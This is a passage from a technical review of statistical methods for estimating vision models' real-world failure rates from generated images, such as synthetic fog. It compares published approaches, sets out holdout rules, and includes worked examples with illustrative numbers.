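1. Generate images of the new condition and calculate a confidence interval for the model's success rate on them, with error probability α₁.
2. Use the same generator to make images of each earlier condition, and calculate a confidence interval for each real-synthetic gap, with error probability α₂.
3. Sort the lower ends of the gap intervals and take the one in position (T + 1)α₃/2, rounded down. Sort the upper ends and take the one in position (T + 1)(1 − α₃/2), rounded up.
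4. Add the chosen lower end to the lower end of the interval from step 1, and the chosen upper end to its upper end.

Under exchangeability, the result contains the real success rate with probability at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂ + α₃). It can miss the real rate only if the generated sample of the new condition is unrepresentative by chance, a gap measurement is too far off by chance, or the new gap lies outside the chosen range. These errors have probabilities of at most α₁, α₂ and α₃, respectively, so the probability that at least one occurs is at most their sum.

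Suppose the model succeeds on 90% of the generated flood images, and its gaps on the earlier conditions, in percentage points of success rate, are 1 for rain, 4 for snow, 3 for fog and −2 for night. If we ignore sampling error for now, adding the smallest and largest gaps to 90% gives a success rate on real flood images between 88% and 94%, or a failure rate between 6% and 12%.

The range from the smallest to the largest of the other four gaps contains the flood gap with probability only 3/5. The flood gap is equally likely to have any of the five ranks among all five gaps, and it falls outside the range if it ranks first or last. Allowing, say, 5% for the two kinds of sampling error lowers the guarantee to 55% and widens the interval.

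The developer can't get more confidence out of four conditions by taking a wider range, since the data contain no gap beyond the smallest and largest. In the formula, asking for a smaller α₃ moves the chosen positions to 0 and T + 1, where Tan and Zrnic set the limits to minus and plus infinity. Finite limits on both sides require α₃ to be at least 2/(T + 1). A developer who only wants to know how bad things could be needs a limit on one side, and can put all of α₃ there. This gives the following best possible confidence levels, before any allowance for sampling error:

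| Earlier conditions | Limits on both sides | Limit on one side |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 80% |
| 9 | 80% | 90% |
| 19 | 90% | 95% |
| 39 | 95% | 97.5% |

ACDC covers four conditions, and it is hard to think of 39 kinds of weather and lighting that differ meaningfully. Splitting each condition by city would produce more tasks, but not much more information about a new condition. If the generator draws rain badly in every city, the gaps for rain in ten cities will be nearly the same, and the generator will have a different fault when it draws floods.

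The gaps can move the interval as well as widen it. If night had a gap of 2 instead of −2, the range for floods would be 91% to 94%, entirely above the 90% measured on generated images. Tan and Zrnic also suggest a single corrected estimate, the generated score plus the average gap. The original four gaps average 1.5, so the estimate is 91.5%.

They tested the method on surveys and comparisons between AI models, but not on images. For the political survey, they measured gaps on 33 ratings from 2016 and used them to correct the same number of ratings from 2020. The intervals contained the 2020 result 97% of the time, but their median width was 29.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In a simulation with 40 earlier tasks, each with 1,000 real and 2,000 synthetic data points, the gaps had a standard deviation of only 2.5 percentage points, but the 90% intervals averaged 26 points wide. Most of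 the proportions they estimated were far from 0 and 1, where sampling noise is larger than it would be for a rare failure. Even so, an interval near that width couldn't distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 10%.

Some of this width comes from estimating the success rate over all possible real images. Tan and Zrnic give a simpler version that estimates the score on the particular real test set the developer would have collected. It uses the measured gaps without adjustment and applies the whole error allowance to their ranks. When they estimated how often people preferred each of 73 AI models to its competitors, this version cut the median interval width from 6.7 to 3.2 percentage points, and 91.8% of the intervals contained the rate being estimated, against a target of 90%.

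### Is a flood exchangeable with rain?

Tan and Zrnic warn that exchangeability is a substantial requirement. They consider it natural for repeated surveys that measure related quantities, or for AI models from similar families. In one test, the earlier tasks were presidential approval ratings on ten dates, and the new tasks were ratings on two later dates. All eight new intervals contained the survey results, but the later surveys used the same question and the same kind of panel.

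A missing weather condition is different because it is missing due to being rarer or more dangerous to record than rain or night. An image generator was probably trained on fewer pictures of it, and may draw it less accurately. Its labels may also be less reliable if the weather hides more of the scene. Either problem could make the gap for the missing condition systematically larger or smaller than the gaps for the recorded ones.

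The developer can look for such a pattern among the conditions that have real data. Suppose the gaps measured in fog grow steadily as visibility falls from 600 metres to 400, 300 and 150. If the gaps were exchangeable, they would appear in that order only once in 24 times. The trend would be a good reason to expect a larger gap at 50 metres, which is outside the measured range. With so few conditions, however, the lack of a visible trend would be weak evidence for exchangeability.

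Exchangeability is more plausible between models. If ten earlier models have scores on both real and generated fog, a new model of similar design may well have a similar gap between its two scores. But measuring the earlier models' gaps requires real photographs of fog, and a developer who has those can usually run the new model on them.

Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over many possible new conditions. The method succeeds for at least a certain share of the conditions drawn from the population, but it may be less likely to succeed for floods in particular.

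For tasks that aren't exchangeable, Tan and Zrnic prove a weaker guarantee. The developer first gives each earlier condition a weight w between 0 and 1, according to how relevant it seems. The interval then contains the real value with probability at least

1 − (α₁ + α₂ + α₃) − (ε_L + ε_U).

The penalties ε_L and ε_U measure how far the lower and upper ends of the gap intervals are from being exchangeable. ε_U is computed from the list of upper ends for all the conditions, including the unknown one for the new condition. Each earlier condition has a distance, which is the total variation distance between the distributions of this list before and after swapping that condition's entry with the new condition's. ε_U is the weighted sum of these distances. Each distance is multiplied by that condition's share of the total weight, which includes a weight of 1 for the new condition. ε_L is defined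 the same way for the lower ends.

These distances are measured on a short list of gaps instead of millions of pixels, so they can be much smaller than the distance between real and generated images. If each penalty were 0.1, the 60% guarantee for four conditions would fall to 40%. But if the new condition's gap interval always lay above the other four, every swap would be fully detectable, each penalty would be 4/5 with equal weights, and the guarantee would fall to zero. The developer can't calculate the penalties, because the new condition's gap is unknown.

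Weighting can reduce the penalties, for example by giving moderate fog more weight than night when the target is dense fog. But it also lowers the confidence that the same data can support. For the limits on both sides to be finite, α₃ must now be at least 2 divided by one plus the sum of the weights. With weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, this is 2/3.5, so the highest possible confidence falls from 60% to 43%.

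### Correcting the estimate with a few real images

Suppose the developer collects 200 real photographs of the condition. The developer could ignore the generated images and report the failure rate on the real ones, or use the real photographs to correct the failure rate measured on a much larger generated set. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for the second option, combining a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions.

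Let Y be 1 if the model fails on a real photograph and 0 otherwise, and let F be the same for a generated counterpart of that photograph. The average of Y is the real failure rate, and it splits into two parts:

E[Y] = E[F] + E[Y − F].

The developer can estimate the first part from a large number N of generated images, and the second from a small number n of pairs. Adding the two estimates gives

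(average of F over N generated images) + (average of Y − F over n pairs).

The second term, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier apart from its sign, removes the bias however poor the generated images are. Since the two samples are separate, their variances add. The 95% interval is therefore the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(σ²_F / N + σ²_(Y−F) / n),

where σ²_F is the variance of F and σ²_(Y−F) is the variance of the difference. Using the real photographs alone gives 1.96 × √(σ²_Y / n). When N is large, the correction helps if Y − F varies less than Y does.

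A developer could obtain pairs from a dataset like ACDC by adding fog to the clear photograph that accompanies each foggy one. The generated foggy image and the real one would show different cars and pedestrians, so the model's failures on one would match its failures on the other less often.

The table gives two invented outcomes for 200 pairs. In both, the model fails on 16 real photographs (8%), 19 generated counterparts (9.5%), and 10% of another 10,000 generated images.

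| | Good agreement | Poor agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on both images | 14 | 9 |
| Fails only on the real one | 2 | 7 |
| Fails only on the generated one | 5 | 10 |
| Fails on neither | 179 | 174 |
| Correlation between failures | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Corrected estimate, with 95% interval | 8.5% ± 2.7 | 8.5% ± 4.1 |

In both columns the correction is 8 − 9.5 = −1.5 points, which lowers the estimate from 10% to 8.5%. The real photographs alone give 8% ± 3.8 points. Adding the generated images narrows that interval as much as another 200 real photographs would if agreement is good, but widens it if agreement is poor. In that case the developer would do better to ignore the generated images.

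The difference comes from the pairs that disagree. The variance of Y − F is

σ²_Y + σ²_F − 2ρσ_Yσ_F,

where ρ is the correlation between Y and F. This is smaller than σ²_Y only if ρ is greater than σ_F/(2σ_Y), which is 0.5 when real and generated failures are equally variable. For uncommon failures, a rough check is to count. The correction saves data if the pairs that disagree are fewer than the failures on real photographs. In the table there are 16 real failures, and 7 pairs disagree in one case and 17 in the other.

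The same variance explains why a generated test can rank conditions well without reducing the number of real images needed. The ranking is right if average failure rates rise from rain to fog to night in both the generated and the real images. For the correction to reduce the number of real images needed, the generated images must also help predict which individual foggy photographs the model fails on.

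Very rare failures are the hardest case. Suppose the model succeeds on all 200 real photographs and all 200 counterparts. By the earlier calculation, it could still fail on up to 1.5% of real photographs whose counterparts cause no trouble. Even a million generated images without a failure can't lower that figure, which is the same upper bound that the 200 real photographs give on their own. (The interval formula is no help here, since with no disagreements it gives a variance of zero.)

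The correction also requires the pairs and the additional generated images to represent the same population of scenes. If the 200 pairs come from Swiss roads and the 10,000 further images from German city centres, the measured difference may not apply to the German images. The basic method assumes that both samples are drawn independently from one distribution, though Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to some kinds of distribution shift. Of the four errors, the pairs correct for appearance and for wrong labels on the generated images, but not for mix error if the 200 real photographs are unlike the fog that the car will meet.

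### Pairing robot trials with simulations

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of correction on a robot arm. Its method, SureSim, pairs each physical trial with a simulated trial of the same object in the same position, then adds many more simulations. Its intervals remain valid for small samples, unlike those from the normal approximation in the example above.

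The robot had to pick up toy kitchen items and other objects and put them on a plate or in a box. Badithela and colleagues photographed about 120 real objects and used software to turn each photograph into a 3D model. They took objects for the additional simulations from an existing collection of over 2,100. They scored each physical trial from 0 (did not grasp the object) to 1 (completed the task). They used 60 pairs in each analysis and calculated 90% intervals.

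They tested two control programs. One was trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate and tested on other objects. Its real and simulated scores, averaged over five starting positions per object, had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulations narrowed the interval from an average width of 0.187 to 0.16 and cut the number of physical trials needed for the same precision by over 25%.

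The other program, π₀, is a general-purpose robot model that they had trained further on seven objects. With four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. Without the fourth position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and there was no saving from simulation.

The fourth position was difficult both in reality and in simulation, while the other three were easy in both. The simulation could be used to separate hard positions from easy ones, but not to predict which trials would fail among the easy ones. Generated fog may well have the same limitation. If a test mixes light and dense fog, real and generated failures could correlate well simply because the model fails more often in dense fog, and the correlation could vanish within dense fog alone.

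More simulation didn't overcome this limit. In a check on π₀ with four starting positions, Badithela and colleagues drew up to 50,000 simulated results from their collection, with replacement. SureSim's interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000, at a width set by the differences in the 60 pairs.

The savings also came after considerable work to make the pairs agree. The researchers scanned the room, matched the camera positions, and averaged 20 slightly different simulated positions for each real one. They also had to assume that the 120 real objects represented the objects they cared about, although the additional simulated objects came from another collection. A developer who generates fog images would face the same problem if the source photographs came from another dataset.

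### A guarantee against bad synthetic data

Pairing isn't always possible, and a developer may want to pool the real and generated images instead. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to do this while limiting how much the generated images can raise the chance of error. Suppose the developer will release a model only after a statistical test shows that it fails on fewer than 5% of real images. The developer normally accepts a 5% chance of wrongly approving a model that doesn't meet this standard, and would accept 7% at worst.

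The method tests the model on the real images at the 5% and 7% levels, and on the pooled real and generated images at the 5% level. It approves a model that passes either the 5% test on real images or both of the other tests. A model that passes at 5% also passes at 7%, so every approved model has passed the 7% test on real images. The chance of approving a bad model is therefore at most 7%, however misleading the generated images are.

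This protection also limits the benefit. If the model makes no mistakes, the strict test needs 59 real images, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. The 7% test needs 52, so even the best possible generated images can save the developer only seven real ones. A larger tolerance would save more, but it would also increase the risk if the generated images are poor.

Tan and Zrnic suggest another combination, which can save much more. The developer calculates one interval from the few real images and another from the gaps on earlier conditions, then keeps the values in both. If each interval has a 5% chance of being wrong, the overlap has at most a 10% chance. But the second interval is valid only if the conditions are exchangeable, and with four earlier conditions it can't reach 95% confidence.

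### Methods that need a real test set

*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) introduced 3S testing, which starts from a real, labelled test set. The developer trains a generator on that set, uses it to produce extra examples of a small group in the set, and scores the model on them. The paper used tables of medical and financial data, not images.

A generator may improve accuracy estimates for a small group because it learns relationships from the whole test set and applies them to that group. In the paper's experiments, this often worked. For groups defined by two features at once, such as young women, the average error in the estimated accuracy was 11.9 percentage points with the generator, compared with 20.3 with the real test examples alone. These results exclude combinations with fewer than 100 samples. When groups were reduced to fewer than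 10 real samples, the uncertainty intervals became 10 to 20 points wide, and the paper advises collecting more data in such cases.

3S can also simulate a change in the population. Van Breugel and colleagues trained the generator on American prostate cancer patients and then used it to predict how models would perform on British ones. They supplied the distribution of up to four features among the British patients, and the generator produced the remaining features. The average error in estimated accuracy was 2.3 points, compared with 25.8 when using the American test data without adjustment, and the method ranked the models correctly.

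This works only if the other features depend on the known ones in the same way in both countries. For a vision system, the equivalent would be predicting performance in a place with more night driving from a test set that already includes night images. Fog changes how the same street looks, and a generator trained only on clear streets can't supply information about that change.

Their comparison of generators also shows why a general measure of similarity is not enough to rely on. On a scale where 0 means identical, one generator had a divergence from the real data of 0.03 and another 0.09. For the largest group, the estimated accuracy was wrong by 0.3 points with the first generator and 16 points with the second. For the second-largest group, even the first generator's estimate was wrong by nearly 18 points.

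Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, derive a mathematical bound on a model's true error from a small real test set and a large synthetic one. They divide the data into regions, typically one around each real example, and choose synthetic examples in each region. When the synthetic set is large, the bound is approximately

true error ≥ e − d − B.

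Here e is the model's error on the synthetic examples, d is the average difference in loss between synthetic and real examples in the same region, and B is an allowance for having few real examples. The bound holds with a probability the developer chooses, which was at least 80% in the experiments.

This is a *lower* bound on the error. It can show that a model's error is at least a certain size, which may be enough to reject the model, but it can't show that the model is safe. Hoang Thanh and colleagues list the lack of an upper bound as a limitation.

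It also needs real examples, and the authors recommend several hundred. If the regions have equal weight and the developer allows a 5% chance of error for this step, B is about 5.5 percentage points with 500 real examples and 17 points with 50. Their theorem assumes that the real examples are a random sample, but for their main tests they deliberately chose 300 examples of the more common class and 200 of the rarer one.

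In most of their experiments, they also trained the generator on the large dataset that defined the true error, which no developer with scarce data could do. They also tried training it only on the small test set. In that case, a neural network that predicted whether bank customers would accept an offer had an error of 46.5% on the generator's unselected output, compared with a true error of 10.5%. The bound was still reasonable at 8.3%.

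The reason is a step in their proof showing that e − d cannot exceed the model's error on the real examples, with each example weighted by the share of synthetic data in its region. The synthetic examples therefore change how much each real example counts, which helps when a test set has too many examples of one class. But if the model makes no errors on the real examples, the bound is zero no matter how many synthetic examples it gets wrong.

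## Experiments on what must be held out

A generated test image can be new to a model even if the training data included the same street, very similar fog, or other images from the same generator. Suppose a developer trains a model on clear photographs, including one of a tram stop, and then adds fog to that photograph for the test. The model was not trained on the foggy version, but it may have memorised where the kerb runs. If the developer also used the same fog software on some training images, the model may have learned to exploit quirks of the software that real fog lacks. In both cases, the test score rises without the model getting any better in real fog.

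### Five levels of holding out

Developers can keep five things out of training and validation:

| Held out | Rule for the test images | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Source image | No version of the same photograph appears in training or validation | The model hasn't simply memorised the photograph |
| Place or sequence | No photograph of the same street, or from the same drive, appears there either | It copes with this fog on unfamiliar streets |
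| Severity setting | The fog has a density that the developer didn't use before | It copes with densities it hasn't practised on |
| Generator | Different software makes the fog | Its success doesn't depend on one generator's quirks |
| Whole condition | Training and validation contain no fog, real or generated | It copes with a condition it hasn't met |

A developer can choose each level separately, for example by testing with a new generator on old streets or with old software on new streets.

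Source images affect the margin of error as well as the score. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) calculates some of its confidence intervals by resampling source photographs, each with all its synthetic variants. If a generator works from text alone, the prompt takes the place of the source photograph. In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) made six images from each prompt, two with each of three generators, so a developer dividing such a collection should keep all six in the same split.

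Searching for duplicates afterwards is a weaker safeguard. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) compared 1,727 generated faces with 558 real test photographs and found no copies. On average, the generated faces resembled the test photographs less than real training photographs of other patients did. The study notes that this doesn't establish independence from the generator's original training data. The same worry applies to commercial image editors, which may have been trained on the public street photographs that developers ask them to edit.

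The second level matters for driving data because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Mohamed and Huang used 270 driving scenes with about 1,000 images each and split them by scene. A random split of the images would have put almost the same view in both training and test. Comparing a random split with a split by location measures how much worse a model does in unfamiliar places. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) calculates this as a "spatial penalty", the score under a random split minus the score when whole blocks of land are held out.

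### Training on something similar

Leaving fog out of training doesn't fully hold out the condition if something else in training looks like fog. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, studied this with augmentations, the random changes that developers make to training images to help a model generalise. In a small experiment, they tested models on motion blur after leaving blur out of training. Augmentations that overlaid shifted copies of an image still helped, because the overlaid copies look blurred, but colour changes did not.

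To measure similarity, they used the last hidden layer of a trained classifier, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features. For an image operation *t*, let f(t) be the average change in these features that *t* causes. The distance between a training scheme and a test corruption *c* is then

d = min ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖,

where f̄(c) is the average of f over random versions of the corruption, and the minimum runs over 100,000 augmentations *a* sampled from the scheme. Mintun and colleagues took the minimum because a few similar images are enough to help. When they trained a model on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noise in the mixture was almost zero. A developer who foggies only a small part of the training set has therefore still given the model substantial practice.

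They calculated this distance for 512 combinations of nine augmentations and compared it with the errors of models trained on each. The Spearman correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions. It was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.68 for artificial fog, but only 0.27 for brightness.

They then designed 30 new corruptions and picked the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark of artificially corrupted photographs. They matched the severities so that a model with ordinary training made about as many errors on the new set as on the old one. The table gives some of the error rates, in percent:

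| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, beat ordinary training by 8.8 points on the old benchmark and by 1.1 on the new one. On the new benchmark it also fell behind AutoAugment, which it had beaten by 5.7 points on the old one. AugMix, a broader mixture of operations, kept 5.3 points of its 8.9-point advantage, so some of the robustness was general. Five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, which makes it unlikely that the new benchmark was simply harder.

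Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing the corruptions into validation and test groups that don't resemble each other. All their corruptions are artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how well such benchmarks predict performance in real weather. For a fog test, the concern is augmentations that lower contrast or whiten the picture.

Photographs from the web cause a similar problem on a larger scale. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of web images that developers use for training, and easily found pictures resembling the corruptions in ImageNet-C, including its weather effects. If a model was first trained on such data, that training probably included images of fog, even if its developer leaves fog out of later training. To test models on unfamiliar distortions, Li and colleagues had to invent six highly artificial ones, such as rebuilding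 a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures.

A developer can't learn how a model handles fog by testing it on mosaics. A fog test is still valid if the model has already seen real fog in training, because what it learned from foggy photographs on the web should also help it in real fog. However, the score isn't evidence that the model will cope with conditions that the web rarely shows.

### When one generator supplies both training and test images

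Exposure to the test generator is more harmful, because the model learns quirks that photos of real fog don't have. Khan and colleagues showed how easily networks pick up such quirks by training 17 of them to distinguish real pictures from generated ones, at a width of only 32 pixels. The networks were right 97% to 99.9% of the time on pictures from the three generators they had trained on, but 79% to 96% of the time on pictures from a fourth.

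They also took networks that already sorted real pictures into ten classes and trained them further on generated pictures alone. ResNet-50 improved from 84.7% to 98.7% on new pictures from the same generators, but its accuracy on real pictures fell from 93.7% to 52.0%. ViT-Base/16 reached 99.9% on the generated pictures and stayed at 95% on real ones. The two networks were therefore about one point apart on generated pictures and 43 points apart on real ones. Most developers would mix in real pictures and lose less accuracy, but a test made with the training generator wouldn't show how much they had lost.

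Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023), in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, measured this bias using tables of data instead of images. They trained 20 copies of one generator on the same real data, each from a different random starting point. Then they trained a predictive model on the output of one copy and scored it on real data, on new data from the same copy, and on data from the other copies. These are averages over 20 runs, on a scale that ends at 1:

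| Dataset | Real data | Same copy | Other copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons (artificial) | 0.775 | 0.892 | 0.753 |
| Circles (artificial) | 0.508 | 0.819 | 0.506 |
| Adult income | 0.785 | 0.784 | 0.775 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.711 | 0.877 | 0.769 |
| Covid-19 | 0.912 | 0.832 | 0.815 |
| Mean | 0.738 | 0.841 | 0.724 |

On the circles data, the model did barely better than guessing on real examples but scored quite well on examples from the generator that made its training data. The generator had produced false patterns, which the model learned and which appeared again in the test data. Other copies of the generator made different mistakes, so testing on their data removed most of the overestimate. Some estimates were still inaccurate, such as the Covid-19 score, which was almost 0.1 too low.

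The bias also affected rankings. Among seven kinds of model for the prostate cancer data, logistic regression, a simple method, did best on real data and a deep neural network did worst. Testing on the same copy ranked logistic regression fourth and the deep network fifth, and the resulting order had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with the real one. Testing on other copies gave the real order exactly, although individual scores varied a good deal between runs.

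However, these copies shared a design and training data, so any fault common to all of them would go unnoticed. Separately developed image generators can share faults too. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, passed real photographs through the components that three generators use to compress and restore images, then trained classifiers on the results. When the classifiers had only fine detail to work with, their accuracy on real photographs was 37% to 38% for all three generators, compared with 52% after training on the original photographs. Switching between these generators wouldn't restore the detail they all lose. A developer should therefore choose a test generator that works on a different principle, not just one from another company.

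### Three training recipes in generated and real fog

Mohamed and Huang provide a direct comparison for fog. They trained an object detector on about 270,000 daytime photographs from Waymo's public dataset, in three versions. One version was clear, one had fog with 150 metres' visibility, and one had a mixture of five visibilities from 50 to 300 metres. They tested the detectors on 150 other scenes, using the same fog software, and on 1,140 real foggy photographs from the Seeing Through Fog dataset. The scores are mean average precision, a standard measure for object detection that runs from 0 to 1, averaged over three training runs:

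| Training images | Clear test | Generated fog, 150 m | Generated fog, mixed | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.335 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.065 |
| Fog, 150 m | 0.293 | 0.319 | 0.305 | 0.063 |
| Fog, mixed | 0.308 | 0.319 | 0.312 | 0.059 |

The recipes' ranking in real fog is the reverse of their ranking in mixed generated fog. A developer relying on the generated test would have picked the mixed-fog recipe, which did worst on the real photographs. The differences between recipes in real fog are small, but repeated training runs varied even less, with standard deviations of 0.001 or below.

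Holding out scenes didn't prevent this mistake, and holding out severities probably wouldn't have either. On the mixed test, the detector trained only at 150 metres scored just 0.007 below the mixed-fog detector, although most of the test's visibilities weren't in its training data. It also scored far above the clear-weather detector, but that lead disappeared in real fog.

The fog software may not fully explain the result, because the real photographs also came from other roads and another camera. All three detectors scored very low, yet a detector trained on part of the real fog dataset reached 0.255 on another part, so unfamiliar surroundings probably account for much of the drop. The clear-weather detector was also the best of the three on clear Waymo photographs. Testing all three on clear photographs from the Seeing Through Fog dataset would show whether it leads there too. If it does,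 its lead in real fog might have little to do with fog.

Two further details count against the generated fog. Mohamed and Huang set the limits on its brightness partly from Seeing Through Fog photographs, which should, if anything, have given the fog-trained detectors an advantage on the real test. They also trained on another group's simulated fog, which didn't improve detection in real fog either. The score was 0.060 with and without it.

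### Choosing a model with synthetic tumours

Developers can also use generated images as a validation set, to choose a model that they then test on real data. Hu, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Synthetic Data as Validation*, tried this with software that outlines liver tumours in CT scans. They saved 60 versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Developers would usually choose among these by scoring them all on a few real scans set aside from training, and Hu and colleagues had five such scans.

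As an alternative, they took 50 scans of healthy livers from other datasets and inserted artificial tumours in three sizes, which gave 150 validation scans. Their software placed each tumour away from blood vessels, gave it a distorted ellipsoid shape, filled it with smoothed noise and brightened its edge. They tested the chosen checkpoints on 70 real scans from the dataset that had supplied the real training scans, and on 120 real scans from a separate collection covering other hospitals. The score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true tumour divided by the sum of their sizes, here in percent:

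| Tumours used for training | Real test scans | Chosen on real tumours | Chosen on synthetic tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Same dataset | 26.7 | 27.0 |
| Real | Other hospitals | 31.1 | 32.0 |
| Synthetic | Same dataset | 33.4 | 34.5 |
| Synthetic | Other hospitals | 33.3 | 35.4 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the improvement from 31.1 to 35.4 on other hospitals' scans, but this came from changing both the training and the way the model was selected. Selecting the model on synthetic tumours added 0.9 points when the training tumours were real and 2.1 when they were synthetic. It helped slightly in all four comparisons, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap in each. The synthetic validation set was 30 times larger and came from more sources, so its size and variety may have mattered more than the tumours being artificial.

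In another experiment, they put artificial tumours into healthy scans from the same collection as the external test, and report that these scans let them identify the best checkpoint accurately. Similarly, a developer could add fog to clear photographs from the city where a car will operate.

The scores in the table are usable because they all come from real scans that played no part in the selection. The winning checkpoint's score on the synthetic scans would tend to be too high, as on any validation set used to choose a checkpoint. With generated images, selection also favours models that happen to do well on that generator's images, and using more images from the same generator wouldn't correct that.

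Choosing a setting by its score on a real test set can also inflate the reported result. Mohamed and Huang trained their detectors further on real fog at several learning rates, which control how much a model changes at each step, and compared the results on the real test set. They report a gain of up to 0.0117 from starting with generated fog, using the rate that did best on that test set. The detector trained only on real fog used the default rate, so the true gain may well be smaller.

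### A split for a fog test

Suppose a developer has labelled clear-weather photographs from 12 cities, with the distance to each object, and wants to know how well a model will find pedestrians in dense fog. The photographs have never been public, so the image editors are unlikely to have trained on them. The developer could divide the work like this:

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
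| Cities | Eight | Two others | The last two |
| Source of the fog | Fog equation | An image editor | A second editor of a different design |
| Visibility | 150 to 300 m | About 100 m | About 50 m |

Splitting the data by city holds out both source images and places, as long as every version of a photograph stays with its city. The developer chooses checkpoints and settings using the validation images, and fixes the editing instructions and the rules for discarding bad images before running any model on the test images.

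An editor can't produce fog of a specified visibility, but the developer can estimate the visibility afterwards by comparing the edited picture with its source, since the two should line up. Suppose a van 45 metres away has a brightness of 40 in the source and 189 in the edited picture, where the fog has a brightness of 200. The van's contrast with the fog has fallen from 160 to 11, so t is 11/160, or 0.069. β is then −ln(0.069)/45, or about 0.06, and visibility is about 50 metres. Editors don't follow the fog equation exactly, so the developer should check several objects at different distances.

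To hold out the whole condition, the developer trains a second version of the model without fog images and without augmentations that whiten the picture or lower its contrast. The validation images for this version show rain and night instead of fog. If this version started from a network trained on web photographs, those photographs probably included fog, and the developer should report that with the result.

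It is also worth adding fog to the test cities with the training software, to see which change matters. These invented results give the share of pedestrians that each version finds:

| Fog in the test cities | Trained with fog | Trained without fog |
|---|---|---|
| Fog equation, 150 m | 90% | 84% |
| Fog equation, 50 m | 82% | 70% |
| Second editor, about 50 m | 73% | 71% |

At 50 metres, training with fog appears to help by 12 points when the training software makes the test fog, but only 2 points when the editor does. The version trained without fog does about equally well on both sets of images, so the editor's images aren't harder in general. Most of the benefit therefore seems to be specific to the fog equation, and 73% is a more believable estimate for the fog-trained version than 82%.

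If the developer uses this table to choose which version to release or to improve the training, the two test cities become validation data. The next clean estimate will need photographs from new cities and another source of fog.

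## Comparisons across models: rule-based corruptions against real conditions

Rule-based corruptions look little like real weather, but they might still rank models in the same order as real conditions do. To test this, researchers score many trained models on both corrupted images and real photographs of a condition, then correlate the two sets of scores.

### What a correlation across models can show

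Each model counts as one data point in this design, however many images researchers test it on. A high correlation means these particular models rank in much the same order on the corrupted images as on the real ones, but it doesn't give any model's failure rate.

A developer who has real scores for other models could fit a line to their points and use it to predict a new model's real score, but the prediction may be loose. Suppose real scores vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 points. Guessing the average for every model gives errors with the same standard deviation. Using the line reduces it to 10√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. The result is 6.5 points for a correlation of 0.76, but 9.4 points for one of 0.35, which is hardly better than guessing the average.

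How well a synthetic test ranks models can depend heavily on how its images were made. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) compared 24 face-recognition models on several synthetic collections and seven real ones. The average Spearman correlation with the real collections was 0.87 for the two best synthetic collections, 0.03 for another and −0.52 for the worst, which tended to reverse the order of the models. The best two agreed with the real collections almost as well as the real collections agreed with each other, which is about the most that can be expected of a synthetic test.

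### Effective robustness

The largest early study of this kind, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), tested 204 models in 213 settings. The models classify photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection. The synthetic settings included 38 versions of corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and snow. The real settings, none of which was a weather condition, included ImageNetV2, for which other researchers repeated ImageNet's collection process, and ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds.

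Taori and colleagues wanted to remove the effect of general accuracy, since models that do better on ordinary photographs usually do better on difficult ones too. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a harder one, while another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is one point better on the harder test, but only because it started ten points ahead.

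They therefore asked how much better a model does on the harder test than its standard accuracy would predict:

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the harder one, and β(acc₁) is the typical accuracy on the harder test for models whose standard accuracy is acc₁. β comes from a straight line fitted to the models with ordinary training, after converting each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)). The conversion gives more weight to gains near 100%, where each further point is harder to achieve.

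EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, for example, had an accuracy of 88.3% on ImageNet. The line predicted that its accuracy would fall by 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, to 79.7%, but it fell by 7.5 points, to 80.8%. Its effective robustness was therefore 1.1 points. This was one of the better results among the accurate models, and it required training on 300 million additional images.

Taori and colleagues then checked whether models with high effective robustness on corrupted images also had it on real ones. Among models not trained in the ordinary way, the correlation was 0.24 for ImageNetV2 and −0.01 for ObjectNet. It was higher for two sets of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52.

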